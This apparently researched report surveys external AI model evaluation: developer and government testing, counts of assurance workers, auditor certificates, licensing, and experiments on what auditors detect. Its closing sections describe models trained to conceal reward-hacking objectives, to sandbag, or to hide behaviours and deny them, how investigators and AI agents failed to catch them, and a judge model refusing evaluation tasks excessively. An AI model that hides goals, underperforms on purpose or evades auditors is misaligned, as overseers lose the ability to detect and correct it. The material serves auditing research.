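METR's earlier evaluation of Mythos 5 helps to explain this balance. In June, METR (2026) ran that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities without writing more hard tasks. An evaluator in this position has to rely more on the developer's evidence, so it needs staff who can judge whether the developer's benchmark scores mean what they seem to.

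METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR used one source of information about Mythos 5.1 that it was not allowed to disclose. It also noted that it had not tried to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, which someone could miss if they read only that METR's findings were "consistent" with Anthropic's conclusion.

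The terms were similar for Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) dates its observations of an early version of the model to 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. Early testing gives a developer time to act on the results, but the evaluator doesn't test later changes to the model. METR has also carried out longer investigations at developers, in which it had far more access to internal information.

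### Testing by a rival

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each used tests it had developed for its own models, and each relaxed some safeguards for the other's tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful.

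A rival developer already employs people who can test frontier models, so it does not need to recruit or train them. It may also be less forgiving than a contractor who hopes for more work. But all the models tested were already public, so the exercise could not have delayed a release. Both companies also had an interest in showing that the industry could check itself.

Commercial conflict can easily interfere with developers' testing of each other's models. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude at about the same time, alleging a breach of its terms of service, but said that safety testing could continue. A rival would probably be a poor choice for testing an unreleased model, because its staff would learn what the developer was about to launch.

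### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies under voluntary arrangements and publishes some results itself. In May 2026 it tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model broke through one network in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. No model had previously broken through the second. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that AISI also found Claude Opus 5 modestly worse than Mythos 5 at cyberattacks.

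A government institute does not need the developer's fees, can compare models from different companies on the same tests, and may be able to use classified knowledge of weapons. But when testing is voluntary, the developer can leave the institute out.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let the UK's AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar US organisations had access. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

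The reason is unclear. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after failures in security controls and in a model's behaviour. But AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 while Anthropic restricted it to selected US organisations. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 includes a section on AISI's testing, so the break was short.

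#### The US framework

On 5 May 2026, CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to models before release. President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for 30 days before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

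The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence or take part. Its hiring provisions concern cybersecurity specialists in general, whom the government is to recruit through an existing programme.

A 30-day review adds at most three weeks of work for a team that already gets ten business days, and releases come quickly. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 card on 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. If the government had used the full 30 days for each model, the first two reviews would have overlapped, and Anthropic is only one of several developers.

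The order lets officials raise concerns with developers confidentially, which may encourage companies to speak more openly but leaves the public less informed. On 9 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the president with CDT and other organisations to ask for publication of the framework behind the order. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could put smaller developers at a disadvantage. While the framework is confidential, outsiders also can't tell what qualifications the reviewers need.

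Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also criticized the NSA's role. He told the Associated Press that the agency's discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic (Newsday, 2026). The White House responded to fears of overreach by saying the process was voluntary and limited to advanced cyber models.

Governments can test a model without the developer's permission if its weights are public. In 2025, CAISI downloaded and tested DeepSeek's models. It needed no contract with DeepSeek and could decide what to publish, but it could not start until the models had been released.

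### Team sizes and movement of staff

Figures for the size of testing teams are rare and go out of date quickly. Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, had about 15 members. AISI has reported having more than 100 technical staff. These numbers are not directly comparable because many other people at Anthropic test models and much of AISI's staff does research.

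Job advertisements give some idea of what senior staff are paid. In December 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, to lead its work on measuring and reducing severe risks. Few nonprofits or government bodies could match that salary. OpenAI filled the post two months later with someone from Anthropic, another AI developer.

People also move between developers and the organisations that check them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, both used to work at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Former employees are less independent, but they are valuable to an evaluator because they know where a developer's tests are weak. These examples don't show how often such moves happen.

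### What the cards leave out

Companies choose what goes into a system card. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours could be two experts working for a week or ten beginners working for a day, and readers would judge the result differently. A card lists the testers who took part, so readers have to notice for themselves who is missing. They also can't see which tests a company considered and dropped, or which experts turned the work down.

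Comparisons between companies can also mislead. In Gray Swan's benchmark of hidden instructions, Claude models had classifiers on but lacked some of their other protections. Anthropic understood that Gray Swan had tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. The gap in scores is large, and Fable 5.1 may well be safer, but the models were tested under different conditions.

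Readers usually see outside testers' findings only in the developer's account. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. When a contractor publishes nothing itself, readers can't compare the developer's account with the contractor's own.

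Some gaps in what developers disclose are visible only to specialists. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from one audit of Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a choice it made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the model's card, that the company hardly estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how far to trust the rest of the audit.

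Outside reviewers can at least compare the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how transparent and checkable the cards were, but did not evaluate the models.

Anthropic gives the hours for one cybersecurity firm and the number of participants in its biology exercises, so confidentiality is unlikely to be the main reason that cards omit such figures for other testers.

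## Surveys, interviews and market counts of auditors and evaluators

System cards name some of the people who tested particular models, but they don't show how many others could do the same work. The biggest attempt to count such people is by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its 2024 report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK. They employed about 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly what firms sell minus what they buy in.

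BCS and the trade body techUK were still quoting these figures in 2026. The figures are a weak guide to how many people can audit an AI system, mainly because of who they include as working in assurance.

### Who is in the UK count

The largest group, 225 of the 524 firms, consists of AI developers. Another 182 are "diversified" firms, 84 specialise in AI assurance, and 33 are "in-house adopters", presumably companies that check the AI they use themselves. DSIT estimated that the specialists and developers together had 96% of the workforce, which allows a rough split:

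| Kind of firm | Firms | Employees (calculated) | Employees per firm (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists and AI developers | 309 | about 12,070 | 39 |
| Diversified firms and in-house adopters | 215 | about 500 | 2 or 3 |

The figure in the second row is surprisingly small if the diversified firms include large consultancies and accountancy firms, as seems likely. The first row probably includes many people who work for companies that build AI. They may be excellent testers, but some may only check their own employer's products, so a rival could not use them as independent auditors.

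DSIT doesn't separate the specialists' staff from the developers'. The specialists generated £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion, so if staff numbers followed the same proportions, the 84 specialist firms would have about 4,500 employees. That is still too high as a count of auditors, because the goods and services counted include advice, training and software tools. The total could therefore include trainers and salespeople.

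The count also leaves out people who can do the work. DSIT excluded nonprofits, universities and research organisations because they don't sell commercial services. The count would therefore omit a nonprofit evaluator like METR or a British equivalent of the university team that audited pymetrics.

Another official figure suggests that the definition of assurance was broad. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put AI-related employment at 86,139. If the two studies covered the same kinds of jobs, about one AI worker in seven would be in assurance, which is hard to believe. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* used a narrower category and found only about 66 firms that offer security for AI systems, fewer than half of them headquartered in the UK.

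### How the count was made

The consultancy Frontier Economics made the estimate, and DSIT published its full assessment as an annex. The main report doesn't define an assurance job or explain how the consultants found the firms. They may have used a method similar to that of their earlier study for the ODI, *Data assurance market*, which counted firms that check the quality of data. For that study, they used software to search more than two million UK business websites for keywords such as "data certification" and "IT governance".

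If the consultants counted AI assurance firms in a similar way, the result would depend heavily on how firms describe themselves. It would include a consultancy that advertised AI audits but had never sold one, and might miss a software tester who did much the same work under another name.

The count is also older than it looks. It probably describes the market of nearly three years ago, before the EU's Code of Practice, California's laws or the White House Accord gave developers new reasons to hire auditors. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists what appears to be the study's contract, worth £159,725 and running from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024.

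A 2023 government study identified 17 specialist assurance companies, and DSIT takes the rise to 84 as evidence that the market grew quickly. Some of the rise may reflect a more thorough search, since the later study was about assurance and the earlier one covered the whole AI sector. The UK government's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 firms but also gives 161 as the number of UK-based assurance firms that DSIT had identified. The most likely explanation is that the larger number includes foreign firms operating in the UK.

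Forecasts built on this base are even rougher. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. If employment grew in proportion, the sector would need about 81,000 people, nearly as many as worked in all of UK AI in 2024. The government's later forecast of £18.8 billion assumes that barriers to AI adoption disappear. Software will presumably do more of the work by then, so it is hard to estimate the number of auditors from either forecast.

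### The skills gaps in the 2025 roadmap

The roadmap reports that assurance firms had trouble finding people with the full range of skills, and that small firms struggled to attract and keep them. The government held a roundtable with assurance providers and worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, on what AI auditors need to know.

That research found that every audit role needs knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the sector concerned. Governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need a deeper understanding of complex systems. Official descriptions of existing occupations include the relevant skills, but none combines them into the job of an AI auditor. A data scientist who wants to become one therefore has no obvious course to take or entry-level job to apply for.

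Firms mostly train their own auditors because the courses on sale are expensive or of little practical use. This suggests that the shortage is partly a lack of experience. A firm can send staff on a course quickly, but they need longer to gain experience of situations such as a client withholding a document. In-house training also favours firms that already have senior auditors to teach.

The roadmap doesn't give the number of unfilled posts, how long firms take to fill them or how many applicants they reject. Without these figures, it is hard to tell whether skilled people are scarce or firms are reluctant to pay what they cost.

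Customers' inexperience is a separate problem. DSIT's researchers surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and found that 94% were familiar with compliance audits, but only 62% with bias audits, 37% with model cards and 35% with red teaming. Customers who don't know what red teaming is can hardly judge whether a provider does it well. Poor providers can therefore survive, and even an accurate count of firms would be a weak guide to the supply of good ones.

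### The consortium's work

The consortium chaired by BCS must make this loose collection of firms more like a profession. In its first year, it is due to produce the skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering people who follow it, a description of the information assurance providers need from developers, advice on data standards, and recommendations for the profession's future. It must also consider whether the profession should certify its members or only register them, and whether it should cover developers' internal staff as well as outsiders.

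The founding members include the Chartered Quality Institute, the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society. No specialist AI audit firm is among them. Companies take part mainly through an industry advisory group, although one core member, the British Standards Institution (BSI), sells certification. Leaving specialist firms out of the core group makes it harder for them to write rules that suit themselves, but it also gives the people who audit AI systems for a living less influence.

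Progress has been gradual. techUK's *One year on*, the programme for a meeting on 28 September 2026, describes work on the code, the framework and the information requirements as under way. It also says the sector still lacks an agreed competency framework, clear career paths, and a professional body to set and uphold standards. The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which may matter as much as the training, because skilled auditors can reach different conclusions if they have no common way to measure what they are testing.

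The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. In September, techUK was still inviting views on what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

### Notified bodies and accredited certifiers

Official approvals ought to be easier to count than a loosely defined market. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that will supervise much of the AI market, explains in *Notification* that any state approving a notified body under the EU AI Act must officially inform the European Commission and the other member states.

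It is unclear how many bodies have got through this process under the AI Act. The number is probably small, because several states have been late in setting it up. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, refers to delays in establishing national frameworks for assessing products. Germany's upper house of parliament did not clear the law implementing the Act until July 2026, nearly a year after the EU's rules on notified bodies began to apply. In a statement carried in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's big testing companies, welcomed the law and called for the approval process to start quickly. A Commission document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents, lists planned guidelines on the competence applicants need and how states should approve them.

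Medical devices give some idea of the scale that might be needed. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies that assess medical devices and diagnostic tests under EU law. Some already employ people who understand medical software, which should make it easier for them to add AI expertise. But Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that their association, Team-NB, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of bodies able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from quick and easy approval, but the delays are real. The Act's duties have been postponed, which gives everyone more time.

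Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, are further along. The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, gave its first accreditation to BSI after a pilot. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch and American accreditors had also approved it. DQS (2026), a German certifier, gained American accreditation in February, and ControlCase followed in August. Perry Johnson Registrars also has American accreditation, LRQA has British accreditation, and Bureau Veritas announced Italian accreditation in July (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). With Schellman, which certified Anthropic, that makes at least seven accredited certifiers, and the worldwide total is probably much higher.

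The American accreditor ANAB's page *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements, so applicants there must meet the AI-specific rules on auditors' knowledge. But the number of certifiers is a poor guide to the number of auditors, because one certifier might have 50 people who can lead an AI audit and another might have two. Certifiers also commonly use freelance auditors, so the same person may be part of several firms' capacity. All of these auditors assess management systems, so a developer that needs a model tested for dangerous abilities will have to look elsewhere.

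### What practitioners have told researchers

Interviews can show what the work is like and what hinders it, but not how many people do it. The older evidence is mostly about missing tools and rules. In March 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, after receiving more than 1,400 public comments. It recommended guidelines for AI auditors and federal investment in staff, tools and standards for independent evaluation. Officials evidently believed then that the market would not produce enough of these without help. Anyone could comment, and many organisations that did had products or policies to promote, so the report records opinion at the time and doesn't measure supply.

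For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 AI audit practitioners and catalogued 390 tools. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating findings or getting anyone to act on them. An auditor could measure a known bias fairly easily but had little help finding a harm that nobody had thought to measure. Coding agents have since made test software much easier to write, so some of these gaps are probably less serious now, though getting a company to act on a finding is no easier than before.

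Later in 2024, DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, described its interviews with firms that sell assurance. According to DSIT's summary of that work, larger providers tended to offer audits of a system's whole life with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones more often offered "hands-off" audits of governance. Small and medium-sized firms make up 60% of the UK count, so many of the firms counted may never examine a model.

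*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, is the most useful study of the profession itself. It draws on interviews with 15 people who had experience of assurance, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. The interviewees agreed that assurance should help establish whether people can trust a system and the claims made about it. They also agreed that assurance requires technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and knowledge of risk management.

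They agreed much less on what the work consists of. Several people with backgrounds in fields such as finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards, relationships and consequences. Others were content to use it as shorthand that clients would understand. A survey that asks firms whether they employ AI auditors will therefore get different answers from these two groups, even if their staff do the same things.

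The interviewees thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three areas, and preferred a team of specialists to a team of generalists. One stressed the need for people who can turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Someone who assesses a housing tool, for instance, has to turn a ban on discrimination into a test a computer can run, and may need to know how discrimination happens in housing markets to choose the right test. If this is correct, counting individuals is a little misleading, and it would be better to know how many complete teams a country could put together.

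Fifteen interviews can't establish how common any of these views are. Some interviewees also worked in training or certification, so they had a professional interest in the subject, but their general support for certification was still cautious. They disagreed about who should provide it, and some feared that it would not make practice consistent enough to improve audit quality.

### Routes into the work

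People enter AI auditing from at least four directions, and each group tends to arrive with a different weakness.

Accountants and IT auditors know how to sample evidence, stay independent and sign a conclusion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets standards for attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's own claims. BABL AI's report on pymetrics had a similar form. But accountants and IT auditors may not be able to tell whether a test of a model measured the right thing.

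Security specialists are used to attacking systems and writing up what they find, so many can move into red teaming fairly directly. Those who already audit information security under ISO standards can extend their work to ISO/IEC 42001. Security specialists are less likely to know how to judge bias in a hiring tool.

Researchers do most of the testing of frontier models. They can design an experiment and notice a misleading result, and they usually show their ability through published work rather than a certificate. But a research career gives little practice in checking whether a company followed its own procedures.

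Lawyers and privacy officers know what the rules require and how to question an organisation about them, but they often need a colleague to check the statistics.

### What the main certificates test

When the UK government published its roadmap in September 2025, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued a certificate in AI assurance skills. PECB (2026) has since announced that on 18 August 2026 it became the first body with UKAS accreditation to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. TRECCERT has American accreditation for its personal certificates in ISO/IEC 42001, which holders must renew.

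The table compares some of the better-known options.

| Certificate | People it suits | What it tests | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECB's ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | Auditors of management systems | Auditing an organisation against the standard | Whether the holder can test a model |
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | Qualified IT auditors and accountants | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit techniques | How well the holder handles a real audit |
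| IAPP's AI Governance Professional | Lawyers, privacy and compliance staff | Laws, frameworks, governing the development and use of AI | Whether the holder can run or check a statistical test |
| BABL AI's auditor certificate | Newcomers from several fields | Machine learning, risk assessment, governance, statistics of testing, audit | Knowledge of a particular sector |

ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, introduced its certificate in 2025 and requires candidates to hold an audit qualification already. This is a sensible way to teach auditors about AI, but it excludes machine-learning researchers who have yet to learn auditing. The exam is multiple-choice, as is the IAPP's. Such exams are good for checking whether a candidate knows the steps of an audit, but poor for checking whether they would notice that a client's test data came from the wrong population.

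Practitioners set up the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to organise the profession, promote standards and certify good practice. As working auditors, its members know what the job involves, but they also have an interest in deciding who else may join them.

AIUC, an American company that works on insurance for AI agents, instead certifies the product. Its AIUC-1 standard combines requirements for a company's controls with tests of the agent. The link with insurance is attractive in principle because an insurer that relies on a careless audit may have to pay for the resulting harm. It works less well for harms to people who can't make a claim, or for disasters too large to insure.

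None of these credentials comes with published evidence that its holders find more faults than other auditors. Accreditation is useful because an accreditor checks that a body such as PECB examines people consistently and impartially. It doesn't fill this gap, though, because a consistent exam can still cover the wrong material.

### Who reports a shortage

Many of the organisations that describe a skills gap would earn money from closing it. BCS sells technology qualifications, and it called for AI assurance professionals to be registered before it became chair of the consortium that is considering registration. ISACA and the IAPP publish research on the professions they serve and sell exams and courses. BABL AI sells both audits and training for auditors. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, from the German testing industry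 body TÜV-Verband, calls for independent audits of frontier AI, which TÜV-Verband's members could offer, and for building up the expertise to carry them out.

The shortage may still be real. The Californian business groups that complained of an immature profession would gain nothing from selling courses, although they had their own reason to exaggerate. Better evidence would come from firms' hiring records showing how many people applied, how many could complete a sample audit, and what salary the firm offered.

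The roadmap itself provides the strongest reason to doubt that courses are the answer. The firms it describes had seen the available training and mostly chose to run their own.

### Prices and pay

Audit firms usually quote for each job, so few prices are public. One exception is the pymetrics audit, which was funded by a research grant of a little over $100,000. The hypothetical hiring-tool audit described earlier would cost $140,000 at the same illustrative rate of $2,000 per person-day, but it also includes a psychologist and interviews with applicants. The most basic frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost roughly three to six times as much as the pymetrics audit.

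A six-figure audit is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on AI, but it could cost a start-up with one hiring tool as much as an engineer's annual salary. Cheaper audits exist, but auditors can usually offer them only by doing less, for example by checking the bias figures a company supplies without asking where they came from.

The UK count allows a rough check on pay, since £1.01 billion of value added across 12,572 employees is about £80,000 per person. That figure covers both wages and profits, so average pay in the sector must have been lower unless many firms were losing money, as start-ups often do. In the United States and elsewhere, median pay for people who work only on AI governance was about $150,000 in the IAPP's 2025–26 salary survey.

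These figures are far below the salary OpenAI offered its head of preparedness. That was one very senior post, but the gap helps explain why the shortage is likely to be worst for frontier evaluation. An audit firm hiring people who can test frontier models has to compete with the developers it wants to audit, while a firm that checks management systems competes mostly with other audit firms.

### Whether auditors should need a licence

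Doctors and company auditors need a licence to practise, and some people think AI auditors should too. A licence, unlike a certificate, is required to do the work.

The main argument for licensing auditors is that customers can't judge quality for themselves. Frontier Economics identified this information gap as one of four barriers in the UK market and suggested accreditation schemes for assurance products and professionals. Licensing would give customers a minimum standard, and a regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. It might also help honest auditors resist pressure to soften a finding, because agreeing could end their careers.

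The UK government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with individuals, but thought that setting up a regulated professional body immediately could be premature. In its roadmap, it also warns that certifying processes could imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. A licensing exam could easily have the same effect.

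A licence would also probably reduce the number of people available. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared workers on either side of US state borders where only one state licensed their occupation, and estimated that licensing reduced the labour supply by an average of 17% to 27%. AI auditing is too new to be in that data, and the effect would depend on how hard the licence was to get. Still, losing a fifth of a small profession just as several laws begin to require its services would be a serious problem, unless most of the people who left were bad at the job.

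Critics also worry that large accounting firms would end up with most of the work. Four firms already audit nearly all of the biggest companies listed in the UK. Licensing is only one reason, since large clients also want auditors with offices in many countries and enough money to survive a lawsuit. But expensive approval tends to deter small firms. According to a survey cited in the roadmap, approval under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of technology products, typically took six months to a year, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

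If a licence required several years of work under a licensed auditor, as accountancy often does, large firms would have a big advantage because they can afford to employ trainees. The requirement would also shut out many university researchers, including teams like the one that audited pymetrics. A practical exam open to anyone for a modest fee would favour large firms much less. An examiner could give candidates a system with known faults and count how many they found.

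Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate "tracks", so that people can prove expertise in their own part of the work. This fits the evidence on teams better than a single qualification for everyone. A sensible version might require a licence only for the lead auditor who signs the conclusion, and let that person bring in a virologist or a psychologist who has never taken an audit exam. This approach would work best for established jobs such as bias audits of hiring tools, where examiners could agree on the right answers. For frontier models, a voluntary register of each person's completed audits would probably be more useful for now, because a customer could look at the work itself.

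## Experiments on what auditors can find

Researchers have tested both teams of people and AI agents as auditors. They train a model to have a hidden fault, give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is, and compare their answers with the actual fault.

### Teams of people

Many later tests build on an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, in which a model gets good scores in ways its developers did not intend. Four teams that had not been told the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

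This is encouraging, but four teams is a small sample. If every team had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The sample is also too small to show whether success came from better people, better access or luck. The exercise couldn't measure false alarms either, because it included no models without a problem to find.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest run by researchers from the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, and three that did not. A second team of the same size had to work out which were which.

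The investigators first had 160 person-hours, or 32 per model, to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Confidence after 160 hours | Confidence after 80 more hours, with training |
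|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The team's judgement counted as right if it gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an innocent model at most 50%. After the first phase it was right about one model in five, worse than it would have done on average by tossing a coin for each model. It accused all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging.

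The innocent models had harmless quirks that looked suspicious. Maple, for instance, sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The team also had probes, which measure signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These would have led to somewhat better answers than the tools the team relied on, but the team didn't trust them enough. It had some reason to doubt them, since they raised false alarms too and their results were hard to interpret. Access to a model's internals is therefore of limited use to auditors who haven't learned, on models with known faults, when to trust their tools.

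In the second phase, the investigators found that training Cedar on a single correct answer greatly improved its performance, which showed that it had been underperforming. They also became less suspicious of Maple. But they lost confidence in their correct accusation of Oak, so their score rose only from one to two out of five. They ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the hacking test where it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis indicates that this training would probably have corrected their mistakes about both models.

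This suggests that better access helps only if auditors have time to use it. The evidence is weak, though, because the second phase increased both time and access. Outside testers who see only a model's outputs, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't use the training method.

Training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before testing, since removing it is easier than detecting it. They don't estimate a general detection rate, because the exercise involved one team of investigators and ten models, including five simpler ones in a practice round.

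### AI agents as auditors

Exercises with people are hard to repeat because they need experts with time to spare, and nobody can investigate the same model again after learning the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for agents to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

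The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model checked whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,600 in all. Running that many with human teams would be impractical.

| What the agent could use | Investigations with a correct guess |
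|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that wrote many varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus findings from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent perform worse. The changes meant to make models honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. When it read Petri's findings, it questioned the target only about a third as often. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

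Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of investigations of the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group is most like a future frontier model with a real hidden fault.

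Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the tests, so today's best models would probably find more. But the scoring was generous. An agent could make nine wrong guesses and one right one and still succeed, whereas in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten. Every model tested also had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had nothing to find.

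False alarms matter a great deal when real faults are rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 have a hidden fault, and an auditor flags 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the clean ones. The auditor will flag 4 faulty models and 19 clean ones. A specialist then has to examine 23 models to confirm 4 faults, so a cheap automated auditor could easily create more work for the people who are hardest to hire.

Some tools may also share the faults of the model they examine. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation well but its own poorly. An auditor may therefore need a version of the model from before the fault arose, which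 often only the developer can supply.

### Whether auditors reach the same conclusion

In Petri, one AI model plays the auditor and invents a situation, a second is the target, and a third judges how badly the target behaved. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the information given to the auditor. They used four pairings of auditor and target, and usually ran each version of the test 20 times.

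In some runs the auditor received a real piece of software as inspiration, which other researchers had found makes tests more realistic. The average score for reward hacking, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In other runs the auditor received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract of the paper describing the benchmark was enough on its own to produce most of this rise. Neither the software nor the benchmark information had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions.

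Two audit firms could therefore run the same tool on the same model and report very different rates of reward hacking, even if neither made an obvious mistake. Slater and colleagues recommend careful pilot tests. Pilot tests require someone who understands the tool well enough to choose the settings. A careful auditor would also report how much the result changes under other settings.

OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor in some tests of harmful compliance because the requests looked like a cybersecurity risk. The first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, refused so often that the researchers replaced it with a panel of three other models.

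The three judges agreed moderately well. Their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They read the same transcripts, so their disagreements came from how they judged the evidence.

AI auditors may agree more on simpler questions. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used them to check whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each audited 40 runs, and the researchers found no sign that the verdict depended on the model's developer. All three models reliably detected the conspicuous cheating in five known cases.

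The researchers also inspected 15 audit reports and agreed with every verdict. That is a good sign, but with only 15 reports, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 18%. Inspectors may also be swayed by a finished report's conclusion, so it would be safer to have them judge the evidence before they see the verdict.

Human experts can also differ widely, as the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic did. The company's crop-disease exercise is weak evidence on whether specialists do better than general testers, because it involved only five biologists, and they were writing plans rather than auditing a system. An audit team could measure its consistency with little extra work by having two people grade the same sample separately and publishing how often they agreed.

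### People working with AI agents

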